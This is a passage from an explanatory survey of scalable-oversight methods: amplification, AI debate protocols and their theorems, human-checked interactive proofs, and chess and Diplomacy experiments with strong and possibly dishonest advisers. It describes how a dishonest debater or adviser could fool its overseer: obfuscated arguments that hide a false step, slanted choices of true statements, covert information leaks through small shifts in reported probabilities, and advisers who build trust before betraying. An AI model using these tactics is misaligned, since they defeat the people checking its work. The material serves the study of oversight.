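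### Errors and biases that build up

If n steps must all be right, and each independently goes wrong with probability ε, they all succeed with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ.

| Steps that must all be right | Success with 1% error per step | Success with 0.1% error per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

Trees reach these numbers quickly, since one with three levels and ten questions per person contains 111 people. Someone who wanted to mislead the person at the top could also hide a single false step among hundreds of sound ones, as in an obfuscated argument.

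The natural defence against errors is to ask each question more than once. If three copies answer each question and the majority decides, an error rate ε of 1% falls to 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 0.03%. A series of 100 steps then succeeds 97% of the time, but requires three times as many answers. Some mistakes also don't matter, because a wrong cost estimate for one bus route may not change which transit design is better. A person may also notice that two answers conflict and refuse to conclude anything, as the program in the 2018 experiments could. The majority vote is the most powerful of these defences in theory, but it depends on the copies making different mistakes. Copies of one model will often make the same mistake, and their agreement can then make a wrong answer look confirmed.

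The person's own biases pose the same difficulty, because every copy in HCH has them. Ought's judges tended to believe what they read, and for most steps their average estimate was above 50% even when the claim was false. Ought got its best result by using nearly the most sceptical estimate for each step, but this correction works only if someone already knows which way the judges lean. Smaller questions may leave less room for prejudice, but a large tree gives persuasive answers many chances to spread, since each person passes upwards whatever convinced them. Christiano's hopes for HCH applied only to a human who was "suitably prudent and wise".

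Current training methods create a further problem for the scheme. Dung and Mai (2025) explain in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, an analysis of seven alignment methods, that the scheme is supposed to be safe because every new ability comes from human supervision. The model in the 2018 experiments began with random answers and gained its abilities through the loop, but current language models learn most of theirs beforehand from large amounts of text. A person who splits questions for such a model is therefore working with helpers that may already know more than the person does, and whose abilities were not checked in any earlier round.

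## Debate between two strong systems before a weak judge

In iterated amplification, a person has to think of the right subquestions, which gets harder when the helpers know things the person doesn't. In debate, a second AI system probes the answer instead, and it gains whenever it exposes a flaw. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), having found the idea while trying to understand amplification better.

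### The rules

Debate is a zero-sum game between two agents, Alice and Bob, who see the same question. Each states an answer, and the answers may agree. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, after which a judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. Alice and Bob can be copies of one model that trains by self-play, as AlphaZero did. A reward model can replace the human judge in most debates. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the model's answer alone.

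Alice is still playing an agent-evaluator game against the judge and still gains if the judge accepts bad work, but Bob now gains by pointing out that the work is bad. The scheme therefore depends on what Irving and colleagues call its central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They consider whether this holds in a given setting an empirical question.

### Playing out a line of chess

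Suppose Alice claims that White wins from a certain chess position. A club player can't check this by calculation. With 30 legal moves per turn, ten turns (five by each side) produce 30¹⁰ lines, or about 6 × 10¹⁴. A computer examining a million lines a second would need almost 19 years to check them all.

In a debate, Alice plays White from that position and Bob plays Black. The judge checks that the moves are legal and looks at the final position. If Alice has given checkmate, she wins the debate. The debate covers only one of the 6 × 10¹⁴ lines.

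That one line is evidence about the others because Bob chose his moves to avoid losing. If Alice's claim is false, Black always has a reply that avoids a loss. If Bob is strong and loses anyway, his loss suggests that the lines he avoided were no better for him. But if he misses the only defence, the judge accepts a false claim and can't tell. Irving and colleagues therefore want the two agents to be about equally strong.

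Ten turns may also be too few to finish the game. Irving and colleagues would let an agent argue that the question can't be settled within the limit, provided the agent can show it. In chess, an agent who says that a win would take too long has to avoid losing before the limit.

Irving and colleagues point out that AlphaZero's training works like a debate in which the rules of the game replace the judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) likewise treats any two-player zero-sum game as a debate about who wins it, but notes that few problems have that form.

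### Debates in words

For other questions, the agents narrow the disagreement until the judge can settle it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change that Alice writes and Bob reviews. Bob says that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input. Alice defends the function by tracing it step by step. Bob disputes a step where the code calls a library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the software uses a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

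An agent who drops a point and switches to another argument loses. This rule would be harsh in a conversation between people, but without it a short debate can't stand in for a large tree of arguments. If Alice could abandon each refuted point for a new one, Bob would have to refute them all. Judges may find the rule unnatural, particularly when Alice makes one persuasive point and Bob refutes a different one. Arguments that add up many pieces of weak evidence need an extra rule, which requires Alice to state her confidence in each piece and lets Bob attack a weak one only if she overstated her confidence in it.

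Debate can also be shorter than amplification. In amplification, a person who can compare only two holiday destinations at a time needs several levels of subquestions to find the best of many. In a debate, Alice names a destination and Bob names a better one if he can, so Alice does best by naming the best one first.

### What the PSPACE theorem proves

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the question. A polynomial-time procedure takes a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than such a power, however long the computation takes. Perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns is in PSPACE.

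By the debate theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many statements, gives the right answer. A judge working alone can decide only the problems in P, which are those solvable in polynomial time. A judge who checks a proof offered by one agent can decide the problems in NP. Researchers widely believe, but have not proved, that PSPACE is much larger than either class.

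Counting primes illustrates the method. There are 18 primes below 64, but suppose Alice says there are 19. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and says 11 below 32 and 8 from 32 to 63. The true figures are 11 and 7, so Bob picks the upper half. Alice splits her 8 the same way, and Bob again picks a half where her count is wrong. After six rounds, she is claiming that a single number, say 51, is prime. The judge only has to check that her figures add up at each step and that 51 is 3 × 17. For the primes below 2⁴⁰, about a trillion numbers, 40 rounds are enough.

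The theorem makes strong assumptions, and Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only". It assumes that Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, so Bob always knows which half contains the error. It also assumes that the judge is an algorithm suited to the problem and never makes a mistake. The theorem describes optimal play but doesn't show that training will find it. Irving and colleagues worry, for instance, that both agents might learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies, and then start losing to a liar.

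A human judge might also start with a false belief and refuse to give it up. Irving and colleagues suggest taking majority votes among judges, training them, or restricting debate to questions that people judge well. Later tests have measured how accurate human and model judges are.

Randomness also causes problems. Alice can prove what a fixed simulation will do by halving it, as she did with the primes. If every step includes some randomness, however, she can choose outcomes that each look plausible but lead to an extremely unlikely result, leaving Bob no single false step to point to.

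### The digit experiment of 2018

In 2018, language models weren't good enough to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a network trained to recognise a digit from four or six of its pixels, chosen at random. Both debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge.

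| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | With debate, liar free to change its claim | With debate, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, the liar had to name its digit before the first pixel was revealed. Irving and colleagues tried all nine wrong digits for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them fooled the judge. Committing first made a large difference because it stopped the liar from choosing a digit to fit the pixels already revealed.

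The comparison with random pixels makes debate look somewhat better than it is, because the honest debater chose half of the pixels to be informative. The debaters couldn't lie about a pixel. They also didn't learn, but chose their pixels by tree search with full access to the judge. They knew more than the judge but didn't reason better, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

### Obfuscated arguments

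The theorem assumes Bob can find any flaw, but a real Bob may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Alice exploits this in an obfuscated argument by splitting a false claim into many parts that neither of them can check.

Suppose N is the product of two secret primes, each about 300 digits long. A fast test shows that N isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice claims that N is prime. She divides the possible factors up to the square root of N into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. If all 1,000 claims were true, N would be prime, but exactly one is false because the smaller factor lies in one of the ranges. If Bob could tell which, he could keep dividing that range until he found the factor, but no one knows how to factor such a number in a reasonable time. If he guesses, he has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false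 claim.

Bob can truthfully say that one of the claims is wrong and that he doesn't know which. But a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument with 1,000 steps, and the judge would have trouble telling the two cases apart. In this example, Bob can solve the problem by presenting a short proof that the fast test is reliable, but other cases have no such solution. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) credits Barnes with pointing out the problem in 2020. It arose unplanned when people debated physics questions, where honest arguments could be as long and fragile as dishonest ones.

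A chess player can be in Bob's situation too. Suppose White claims that all 30 of Black's replies lose. An experienced player with the black pieces may feel sure that the position can be held but be unable to find the move that holds it. The played-out line then favours White, even though Black judged the position correctly.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) drops the assumption that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Both work in polynomial time, and the protocol treats human judgement as an oracle, a source that answers any question put to it. One debater writes out every step of its reasoning, the other points to a step it disputes, and the judge asks a human about that step alone. Under the paper's assumptions, the amount of human judgement needed stays constant however long the reasoning is.

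This avoids obfuscated arguments, because a person could have checked every step. But Alice has to write every step. In the software example, she would need documentation that already answered every plausible criticism. If each claim rests on 99 others and the argument has six levels, there are about 940 billion claims at the bottom, so Alice can't write the argument even though one human judgement may be enough to settle the debate.

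A constant number of judgements can still be large. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives a version of the procedure for human judgements that vary from one occasion to the next. When Bob objects, the judge takes 192d² log 100 samples, where d is 150 times a measure of how strongly the result responds to changes in the judgements. If that measure is 1, d is 150 and the judge takes about 20 million samples, assuming a natural logarithm. A tighter analysis might reduce this number, but the theorem alone doesn't make the procedure practical.

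*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols of this kind with a single prover and no opponent.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced prover-estimator debate in 2025. The protocol again splits claims into parts, but Bob no longer has to find the false one. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

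In the factoring example, Bob can give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%. These estimates allow for the one claim that is false, so they don't support Alice's conclusion. They are also right on average, so Alice can't expect to gain by challenging one unless she knows where the factor is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, using not much more computation than Alice, can always find estimates that she can't tell from the truth. An honest Bob therefore wins on average against a dishonest Alice, even when her argument is obfuscated.

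This protection can also make an honest Alice lose. If her conclusion needs all of 1,000 true steps, Bob can give each step a probability of 99.9%, and Alice loses even though her argument is correct. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, meaning those whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of the subclaims change slightly. Alice needs only one stable way of splitting her claim, but she may not be able to find one for some true claims, and the protocol then rejects them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues present this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol can't tell whether an unstable argument is correct.

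An earlier version of the paper defined stability using each subclaim's probability given other subclaims, which left an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects this by measuring changes in each subclaim's own probability.

Even the corrected guarantee has two weaknesses. It holds on average over a set of questions, so the debaters may still be dishonest on a small fraction of them. It also assumes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob then finds a good response. Bob's response may depend on Alice's strategy in complicated ways.

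### Arguments that can absorb errors

The protocol that Li and colleagues introduced in 2026 removes both weaknesses for the same class of stable problems. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining subclaims, such as a majority vote. They also agree on ρ, the greatest sensitivity that an argument may have. A round goes like this:

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and labels each one true or false. Under the agreed rule, the labels must lead to her answer.
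2. Bob calculates how sensitive the answer is to wrong labels. If the sensitivity exceeds ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that come out of the same calculation, and the debate moves to that subclaim.

After d rounds, a human judges the last subclaim, and Alice wins if her label matches the verdict.

Suppose Alice's overall answer is wrong, so at least one of her labels on the subclaims must be wrong too. Bob doesn't know which, but he can pick a subclaim at random, with probabilities chosen to guarantee some minimum chance of hitting a wrong label. The sensitivity is 1 divided by the highest minimum he can guarantee.

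Li and colleagues use the example of a claim that counts as true if most of the correct published papers in a field support it. The table shows this example with 99 papers.

| Alice's argument | Wrong labels needed to overturn it | Bob's chance of picking one | Sensitivity | Chance of catching her after three such rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 support the claim, a majority is enough | 50 | 51% | 2.0 | 1 in 8 |
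| 66 support it, a majority is enough | 17 | 26% | 3.9 | 1 in 59 |
| 50 support it, a majority is enough | 1 | 2% | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| All 99 support it, and all must | 1 | 1% | 99 | 1 in 970,299 |

These chances are for a single debate, and repeating the debate raises them. In the second row, Bob would catch a false answer 99% of the time with about 270 debates, although the full argument has 970,299 claims at the bottom. In general, Bob has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching a false answer in each debate, so the number of debates needed grows with ρᵈ.

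With enough repetitions, the honest procedure is a dominant strategy for each debater, meaning it is the best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, because Bob no longer has to adapt to a particular Alice. The guarantee also applies to each question separately.

Bob's task is now much easier, because he only has to know how Alice's conclusion depends on her labels, not which of them are wrong. But the restriction on sensitivity excludes many ordinary arguments. A proof with 100 steps that must all be right has a sensitivity of 100. Li and colleagues argue that we should distrust a conclusion that depends on every one of many imprecise human judgements. This is reasonable for a survey of research papers, but less so for mathematics, where long chains of exact steps are normal.

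Chess shows how much the original game relied on a skilled opponent. White's claim to be winning is true only if all 30 of Black's replies lose, so its sensitivity is 30. Black moves five times in ten turns, so if Bob picks Black's replies at random, he is guaranteed only a one in 30⁵ (about 24 million) chance of refuting a false claim. A grandmaster playing Black does far better by recognising good moves. A played-out line is weak evidence unless Bob has this ability, which no proof guarantees.

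Li and colleagues also prove a matching limit. Any protocol that only asks for human judgements, and uses nothing about how people reach them, needs a number of judgements that grows at least in proportion to ρᵈ. Stronger proof systems would require reading the "code" behind human judgement, which Li and colleagues think is implausible. They leave open whether a protocol could make better use of Bob's own problem-solving ability, which is what a strong chess player contributes.

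Some developers already train models with something similar to debate. Li and colleagues mention large-scale training for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises that criticism.

### Steering the judge with true statements

A debater may have several honest ways to win. Suppose a clinical trial has three flaws, each serious enough to refute its conclusion. The debater can win by pointing out any of them, but only one makes the manufacturer look dishonest. If he picks that kind of flaw in every debate, the verdicts will all be correct, but the judge will still get a slanted view of the manufacturer.

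Holland and colleagues study this freedom by separating a debater's task, which is to win, from any hidden aim it pursues through its choice of winning arguments. Their formal result covers a narrower case, in which a debater leaks information about a yes-or-no fact unrelated to the question. The debater shifts its reported probabilities slightly in a direction that depends on the fact. Each shift is too small to lose the debate, but the total leaked information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the shift's size. A shift half as large therefore needs about four times as many rounds to leak the same amount.

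Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent also check whether reports over consecutive rounds skew in the same direction. This catches persistent shifts but gives the judge more work, and they don't claim that it stops other kinds of leaks.

The proof shows that a winning debater can put extra information in front of the judge, but it doesn't show that the information changes the judge's beliefs. As evidence for that, Holland and colleagues cite other work in which language models manipulated beliefs without relying on direct falsehoods. The threat also requires a debater with a hidden aim, and rewarding debaters for winning doesn't by itself give them one. But if one debater has such an aim, its opponent has little reason to object to a slanted choice of true arguments, since objecting won't change the verdict. Irving and colleagues suggested telling judges to punish misleading behaviour,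 which would give the opponent a reason to object, though judges would then have to recognise slant when the opponent pointed it out.

### Systems that learn

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that the PSPACE theorem may describe the wrong kind of superiority. They doubt that any AI system will solve the hardest cases of PSPACE or even NP problems. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, seems to solve a very hard problem, it has probably learned regularities in the cases that nature produces. The theory of debate should then explain how debaters learn the right answers, but most of it assumes that they already know what the judge will accept.

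Lechner and colleagues model the debaters as learners who debate a series of questions and find out only the judge's verdict on each. They construct problems in which opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. This goes against the basic idea that opposition in a debate brings out the truth.

Cooperation isn't a straightforward replacement, however. The cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the right answer and raise objections in good faith, and debate was meant for cases where nobody can count on that. The constructed problems also show that opposition can fail, but not that it usually does.

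Their result on mistaken verdicts is more worrying for human judges. They describe problems that debaters could learn with d mistakes if the judge were always right. If the judge gets k debates wrong, every learner's mistakes grow at least in proportion to d × k. With d = 10 and k = 20, this is on the order of 200 mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, 20 wrong labels add on the order of 20 mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly. A small error rate in the judge can therefore produce a much larger one in the model, at least in the worst case.

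Learned knowledge can be hard to defend in a debate. A chess network trained on millions of games may evaluate a position correctly even when there is no short argument for its evaluation. A debater can defend that evaluation by playing the game out, but there is usually no equivalent test for a learned judgement about a medical treatment or a policy.

### Judges who make mistakes while checking

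In most of these proofs, the judge carries out every check correctly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop this assumption. They study a person who questions a single language model, with no opposing debater. The person checks one detail per round, rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

For every round, the analysis requires a limit on the chance that a check would pass a false claim even if the person carried it out perfectly, and another on the chance that the person carries it out wrongly. Given these limits, Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, whatever the model answers. The chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chances that the model answers adequately and the person checks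 correctly.

One example is a test for matrix multiplication, the standard way of combining two grids of numbers into a third. To check a claimed product, the person multiplies both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones, which takes much less work than repeating the multiplication. A wrong product passes at most half the time. The table is based on the assumptions that the model always answers adequately and that every human mistake has the worst possible effect.

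| Human error per check | Checks | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 3.5% | 95% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 5% | 5 | 5.0% | 77% |
| 5% | 10 | 0.3% | 60% |
| 10% | 5 | 7.8% | 59% |
| 10% | 10 | 0.6% | 35% |

More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail. They also spread the person's effort more thinly, which may raise the error rate. Splitting the work helps only if it makes each check easy enough to offset these drawbacks. In Zhang and colleagues' matrix example, five random checks can meet their targets for both kinds of error, while direct multiplication with the same effort does not, but they assumed the figures for how demanding each task is.

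Other checks are much weaker. Suppose an organiser looks for a conflict in a conference schedule by picking one of its 20 requirements at random and comparing it with the records. If one requirement is violated, each check has a 1 in 20 chance of finding it. The organiser would need 59 random checks to bring the chance of missing the conflict below 5%, so it would be better to check all 20 requirements once.

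The structure of the task has to limit false passes, such as through a random choice that the model can't predict. Asking a model to explain itself doesn't limit them, because a false explanation may pass as often as a true one. Any limit on human error has to come from measuring people. Zhang and colleagues tested their procedure only with language models in both roles, so they have no estimate of how often a human checker goes wrong.

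## Weak players with strong advisers in chess and Diplomacy

Like an evaluator with an AI helper, a weak player with a strong adviser can't fully check the advice but has to decide whether to act on it. The result of the game then shows how much the advice helped. The easiest case is when the adviser wants the player to win.

### Help with one or two moves

*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) examines how much chess cheats gain from consulting an engine only a few times per game. Two copies of Stockfish played each other at a reduced strength of 1500 Elo, while a third copy, set to 3190, could choose a limited number of White's moves. Each average in the table comes from a million games, and the last column converts the scores with the Elo formula.

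| Moves the helper chose | How it chose the moment | White's average score | Gain in Elo, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.515 | – |
| 1 | At random | 0.512 | none |
| 5 | At random | 0.585 | 50 |
| 1 | Fixed threshold | 0.656 | 100 |
| 1 | Comparison with waiting | 0.705 | 140 |
| 2 | Fixed threshold | 0.762 | 190 |
| 2 | Comparison with waiting | 0.822 | 255 |
| 3 | Fixed threshold | 0.838 | 275 |

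With the threshold method, the helper compares the moves it would play with the moves White would probably play. When it has one move to give, it steps in as soon as its own moves would raise White's expected score by at least 0.205. With the better method, the helper also considers later opportunities. It steps in only if helping now would gain about as much as the best later opportunity, as predicted by a model that Keren trained on 100,000 games.

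The weak player in this experiment never asks for help or judges it. A single good move at a random moment had no measurable benefit, so nearly all the value came from the timing, which a far stronger engine computed by checking every position. A person who had to decide when to ask would probably do better than random timing but worse than the computed methods. People have some sense of when they are in trouble, since players in the endgame data were more often wrong on the moves they spent longest on.

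People would also gain less than the weakened engine from each good move. Keren compared the engine with Lichess players rated 1500 to 1520 and found that the players were worse at turning an advantage into a win. From positions at move 30 with an expected score of 0.75, the engine averaged 0.81 and the players 0.64. Over all the positions he compared, the difference averaged about 0.08, so he estimates that one well-timed move would bring a human player to about 0.63 instead of 0.71.

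### Human-engine teams

In most human-engine teams, the person chooses when to consult the engine and whether to follow its advice. Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) write in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* that after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted "centaur chess", in which people and computers play together, as a way to keep games competitive.

Kasparov tried the idea himself in 1998, in a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, where each player had a computer at the board. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov thought the engines had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games is a small sample, but the result is consistent with equal help narrowing the difference between two players.

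In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov credited the way they worked with their engines and concluded that weak players with a good process could beat strong players with a worse one. If he was right, skill at using a helper is partly separate from skill at the task, which would be good news for human evaluators. But this was only one tournament, and the engines of 2005 still had faults that an attentive person could correct.

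Human-engine teams still compete mainly in correspondence chess. Players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use engines. The person decides which lines the engines should examine and for how long. Most games in the top events are now drawn, which makes the person's contribution hard to measure. Perhaps the engines play so well that people have nothing to add, or perhaps every player adds about the same amount, so no one gains an advantage. A fair test would match these players against the same engine running alone, with the same hardware and the same number of days. A few decisive games between teams wouldn't show how much the people contributed, because one team may have had faster computers.

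### Advice to novices in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each controlling one of the Great Powers of Europe. They negotiate, write their moves in secret and reveal them all at once. The aim is to hold more than half of the supply centres, the territories that count as points. A good adviser therefore has to help players plan moves and deal with people who may break their promises.

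Gu and colleagues built their adviser from Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program, which negotiates in ordinary language. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports that Cicero won 20 of 24 games against people and presents this as strong evidence of superhuman strategy. That win rate slightly overstates Cicero's advantage, because each game had only two to four human players and Cicero filled the other seats. If all players had been equally good, copies of Cicero would still have won 43% to 71% of the games. But Cicero also held more supply centres than people did when playing the same powers, which supports the claim that it was stronger.

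The adviser showed each player the moves and messages Cicero would have chosen in their place, and updated them whenever the player sent a message. Gu and colleagues ran 12 games with 41 players, some experienced and some novices who had never played and didn't know the rules. On every turn, the researchers randomly gave each player no advice, suggested messages, suggested moves, or both.

| | Suggested moves accepted | Suggested messages accepted |
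|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% | 6.3% |
| Experienced players | 6.4% | 3.4% |

In a regression on supply centres gained per turn, players who received both move and message advice did best. Having no advice was associated with a slight loss, about 0.05 of a centre per turn, and receiving only messages was also associated with worse results. With both kinds of advice, novices did roughly as well as experienced players. In five games where novices had both, only one novice was eliminated before the end. Three or four of the seven players are normally eliminated, so if each game had one such novice, two or three of the five would usually have been eliminated. The difference is encouraging but could easily be luck.

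Players seem to have benefited from advice they didn't formally accept. Many of their messages were close variants of the suggestions, and Gu and colleagues think that reading advice can improve a decision even when the player doesn't follow it. The novices didn't simply copy the advice, since the overlap between their planned moves and the suggested ones averaged 80% at the start of a turn and fell ten points by the end.

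Players sometimes benefited from ignoring the adviser. In one game, the player controlling Italy took Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it on the next turn. The adviser suggested messages to Russia that feigned ignorance. The player wrote to Turkey instead, got its support and held the city. Gu and colleagues believe that people are still better than Cicero at communication, so it may be sensible for a novice to use the program's moves but handle the negotiations personally. The adviser also sometimes recommended attacking a power the player wanted as an ally, because its advice was based on what Cicero would do and didn't account for the player's plans.

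Cicero was a safe adviser in the sense that it suggested what it would have played itself, so a novice could gain by following it without being able to tell good suggestions from bad ones. The experiment therefore shows that strong advice improves a weak player's results, but it provides little evidence about whether the player became a better judge.

### Engines that suit a weaker partner

The best move for a strong player isn't always the best one to recommend to a weak player. People who borrow an engine's move often can't follow it up. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, trained chess engines to avoid this problem and tested them in two team games.

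In the tag-team game, a coin toss before every move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it, and the partners can't consult. In "hand and brain", a format popular with human players, the strong partner names a type of piece and the weak partner chooses a move for that type of piece. The weak partner was Maia, a network trained to imitate Lichess players rated about 1100. The strong partner on the opposing team was a small version of Leela Chess Zero.

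Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of engine:

- One searches ahead using only Maia's own judgement of positions and moves.
- Another looks two half-moves ahead, with models of the other players, and picks whatever gives its team the best average chance.
- The last is Leela with extra training on team games.

All three engines did better than ordinary Leela in both formats. The engine that modelled the other players scored 66% in the tag-team game, and the one that searched with Maia's judgement scored 60% in hand and brain. In ordinary chess, all three lost most of their games to Leela, and the engine based on Maia's judgement scored under 1%. Plain Maia is also weak but did badly as the strong partner, so weakness alone didn't explain the three engines' success.

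In the tag-team games, the engine that scored 66% lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chance with each of its own moves, compared with 1.16 for Leela. But its weak partner lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's lost 4.21. The engine therefore gave up 0.21 points per move in its own play and gained 0.84 in its partner's, though some of that gain came from setting problems for the other team's weak player.

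Nakamura has said that he does something similar when he is the "brain" with a weaker partner, often picking an inferior move that suits the partner better. If honest advisers sometimes recommend inferior moves for good reasons, an evaluator can no longer treat such a recommendation as clear evidence of dishonesty. No people took part in these experiments, so it is unknown how well the method works when the weak partner is a person rather than a model the engine has trained with.

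### An adviser who may want the player to lose

Miller and colleagues proposed using chess to study advice that may be dishonest. A player receives messages from an oracle, a program that can advise but not act. The oracle may be friendly, trained to help the player win, or anti-aligned, trained to make the player lose. Both types play chess far better than the player. The player knows how likely each type is, but not which one is sending the messages.

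Suppose that an honest move raises the player's chance of winning from 50% to 65%, and a dishonest one lowers it to 10%. These numbers are invented. If p is the chance that the adviser is honest, following every suggestion pays off only if

15p > 40(1 − p),

which requires p to be above 73%. But a player who can recognise and reject three-quarters of the bad moves, without rejecting any good ones, needs a p of only 40%. Even mediocre judgement makes a doubtful adviser much more useful.

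A player who rejects suspicious moves will also reject the friendly oracle's best move as a probable trap if it looks bizarre. Explaining the move may not help, because the anti-aligned oracle could send the same explanation. Miller and colleagues conclude that the friendly oracle may have to suggest moves that are strong and also look strong to the player. Its advice then loses much of its value where it is furthest ahead of the player, because the player will mostly accept moves they could nearly have found alone.

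The dishonest adviser faces difficulties too. It has to give good advice most of the time to keep the player's trust, and that good advice may produce a position the player can win without help. If it recommends a losing move and the opponent misses the refutation, the player may notice what happened and stop listening. But Keren's results suggest that a dishonest adviser may not need many opportunities. If one well-timed good move adds about 140 Elo points to a player's strength, one well-timed bad move may subtract a similar amount, though he didn't test this.

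Miller and colleagues would first train a program in the player's role, so that it could learn from millions of games, and bring in people later. The opponent would be trained separately and would not know about the oracles. The player would choose a move before seeing the advice, then keep it or switch to a suggested one, which would show how often the advice changed its choice. They would mainly measure how low the probability that an oracle is honest can fall before the player stops listening. A threshold of 40% would be a worse sign for human oversight than one of 20%.

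Nearly lost positions would have to be counted separately, because a player who is likely to lose anyway might as well follow any adviser. In another version, a friendly and an anti-aligned oracle debate in front of the player. Miller and colleagues only proposed these experiments and hoped someone else would build the oracles.

### Two games of Deception Chess

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested testing whether three expert advisers help a chess player when two of them are lying. He saw this as a way to find out whether people could get useful alignment research from AI systems they can't trust. In 2023 an organiser who goes by Zane ran a small version of the experiment with human advisers, arranging two games and describing the first in *Deception Chess* (2023).

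In the first game, Alex played with three advisers, and all four talked in one online chat. Zane was the honest adviser, and aphyer and Adam Yedidia were the liars. Alex's strength was roughly equivalent to 800–900 on the US Chess Federation's scale, and the strongest adviser's to 1500–1600. The opponent was the program Komodo 12, which had a nominal rating of 1600 on Chess.com, though Zane thought 1200–1300 was a fairer estimate on the federation's scale. Given that estimate, the Elo formula predicts that Alex would score between 5 and 15 points in 100 games without help. The players had three hours and used about two and a half.

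Alex won. The liars had mostly given good advice in the first half to earn trust, and aphyer planned to betray Alex later. But Komodo blundered away its position before aphyer had a real chance. He thought he would quite likely have succeeded if the game had lasted 15 more moves.

At move 21, Zane, the honest adviser, recommended an active queen move. Aphyer also thought it was the best move, so he invented a worry that the queen might get trapped and accused Zane of plotting. Alex trusted Aphyer and played a quieter move. Engine analysis later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so the lie saved Alex from a serious mistake. At move 30, Zane suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning endgame. The sacrifice made everyone suspicious, and Alex chose something else. Miller and colleagues had predicted that honest advisers would face this difficulty. Zane wondered afterwards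 whether he should have kept suspicious-looking moves to himself, even when he thought they were right.

After the game, Alex put 70% on aphyer being the honest adviser. Alex had chosen to judge the moves rather than test the advisers, treated agreement among all three as a strong signal, and avoided positions that looked risky. He found it much easier to judge suggestions than to find good moves himself, which supports the common claim that evaluation is easier than generation, at least at this small capability gap.

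The gap between player and advisers was wider in the second game. Max Thibodeaux was new to chess, while the three advisers were all rated about 1900 on Chess.com. Conor Bekaert was the honest adviser, and Blake Young and Henri Lemoine were lying. The opponent, Komodo 10, had a nominal rating of 1400. The time limit was again three hours, and the game took a little over two.

Max struggled with chess notation, and at least once played a different move from the one his advisers recommended. At move 17, Conor strongly advised exchanging queens, but Max followed the liars. At move 22, Blake told him to capture a rook, but Conor insisted that this was a horrible blunder. Max was afraid of running out of time and captured the rook at once, after which Komodo took his queen. Komodo checkmated him at move 34.

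Knowing which adviser is honest helps a player little if he can't act on it in time. Max said afterwards that he was sure Blake had been lying. He hadn't realised there were two liars, but once Zane told him, he named Henri with 90% confidence. Max still lost, and the player who won had misidentified the honest adviser.

Conor also had trouble making his case. Max couldn't follow more than a move or two ahead, so the advisers argued mostly about general principles, which a liar can appeal to as easily as an honest adviser. One reader thought this was a reason to doubt debate as a safety method, because the right choice in a complicated position usually depends on its details.

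### Whether the novice's confusion counts

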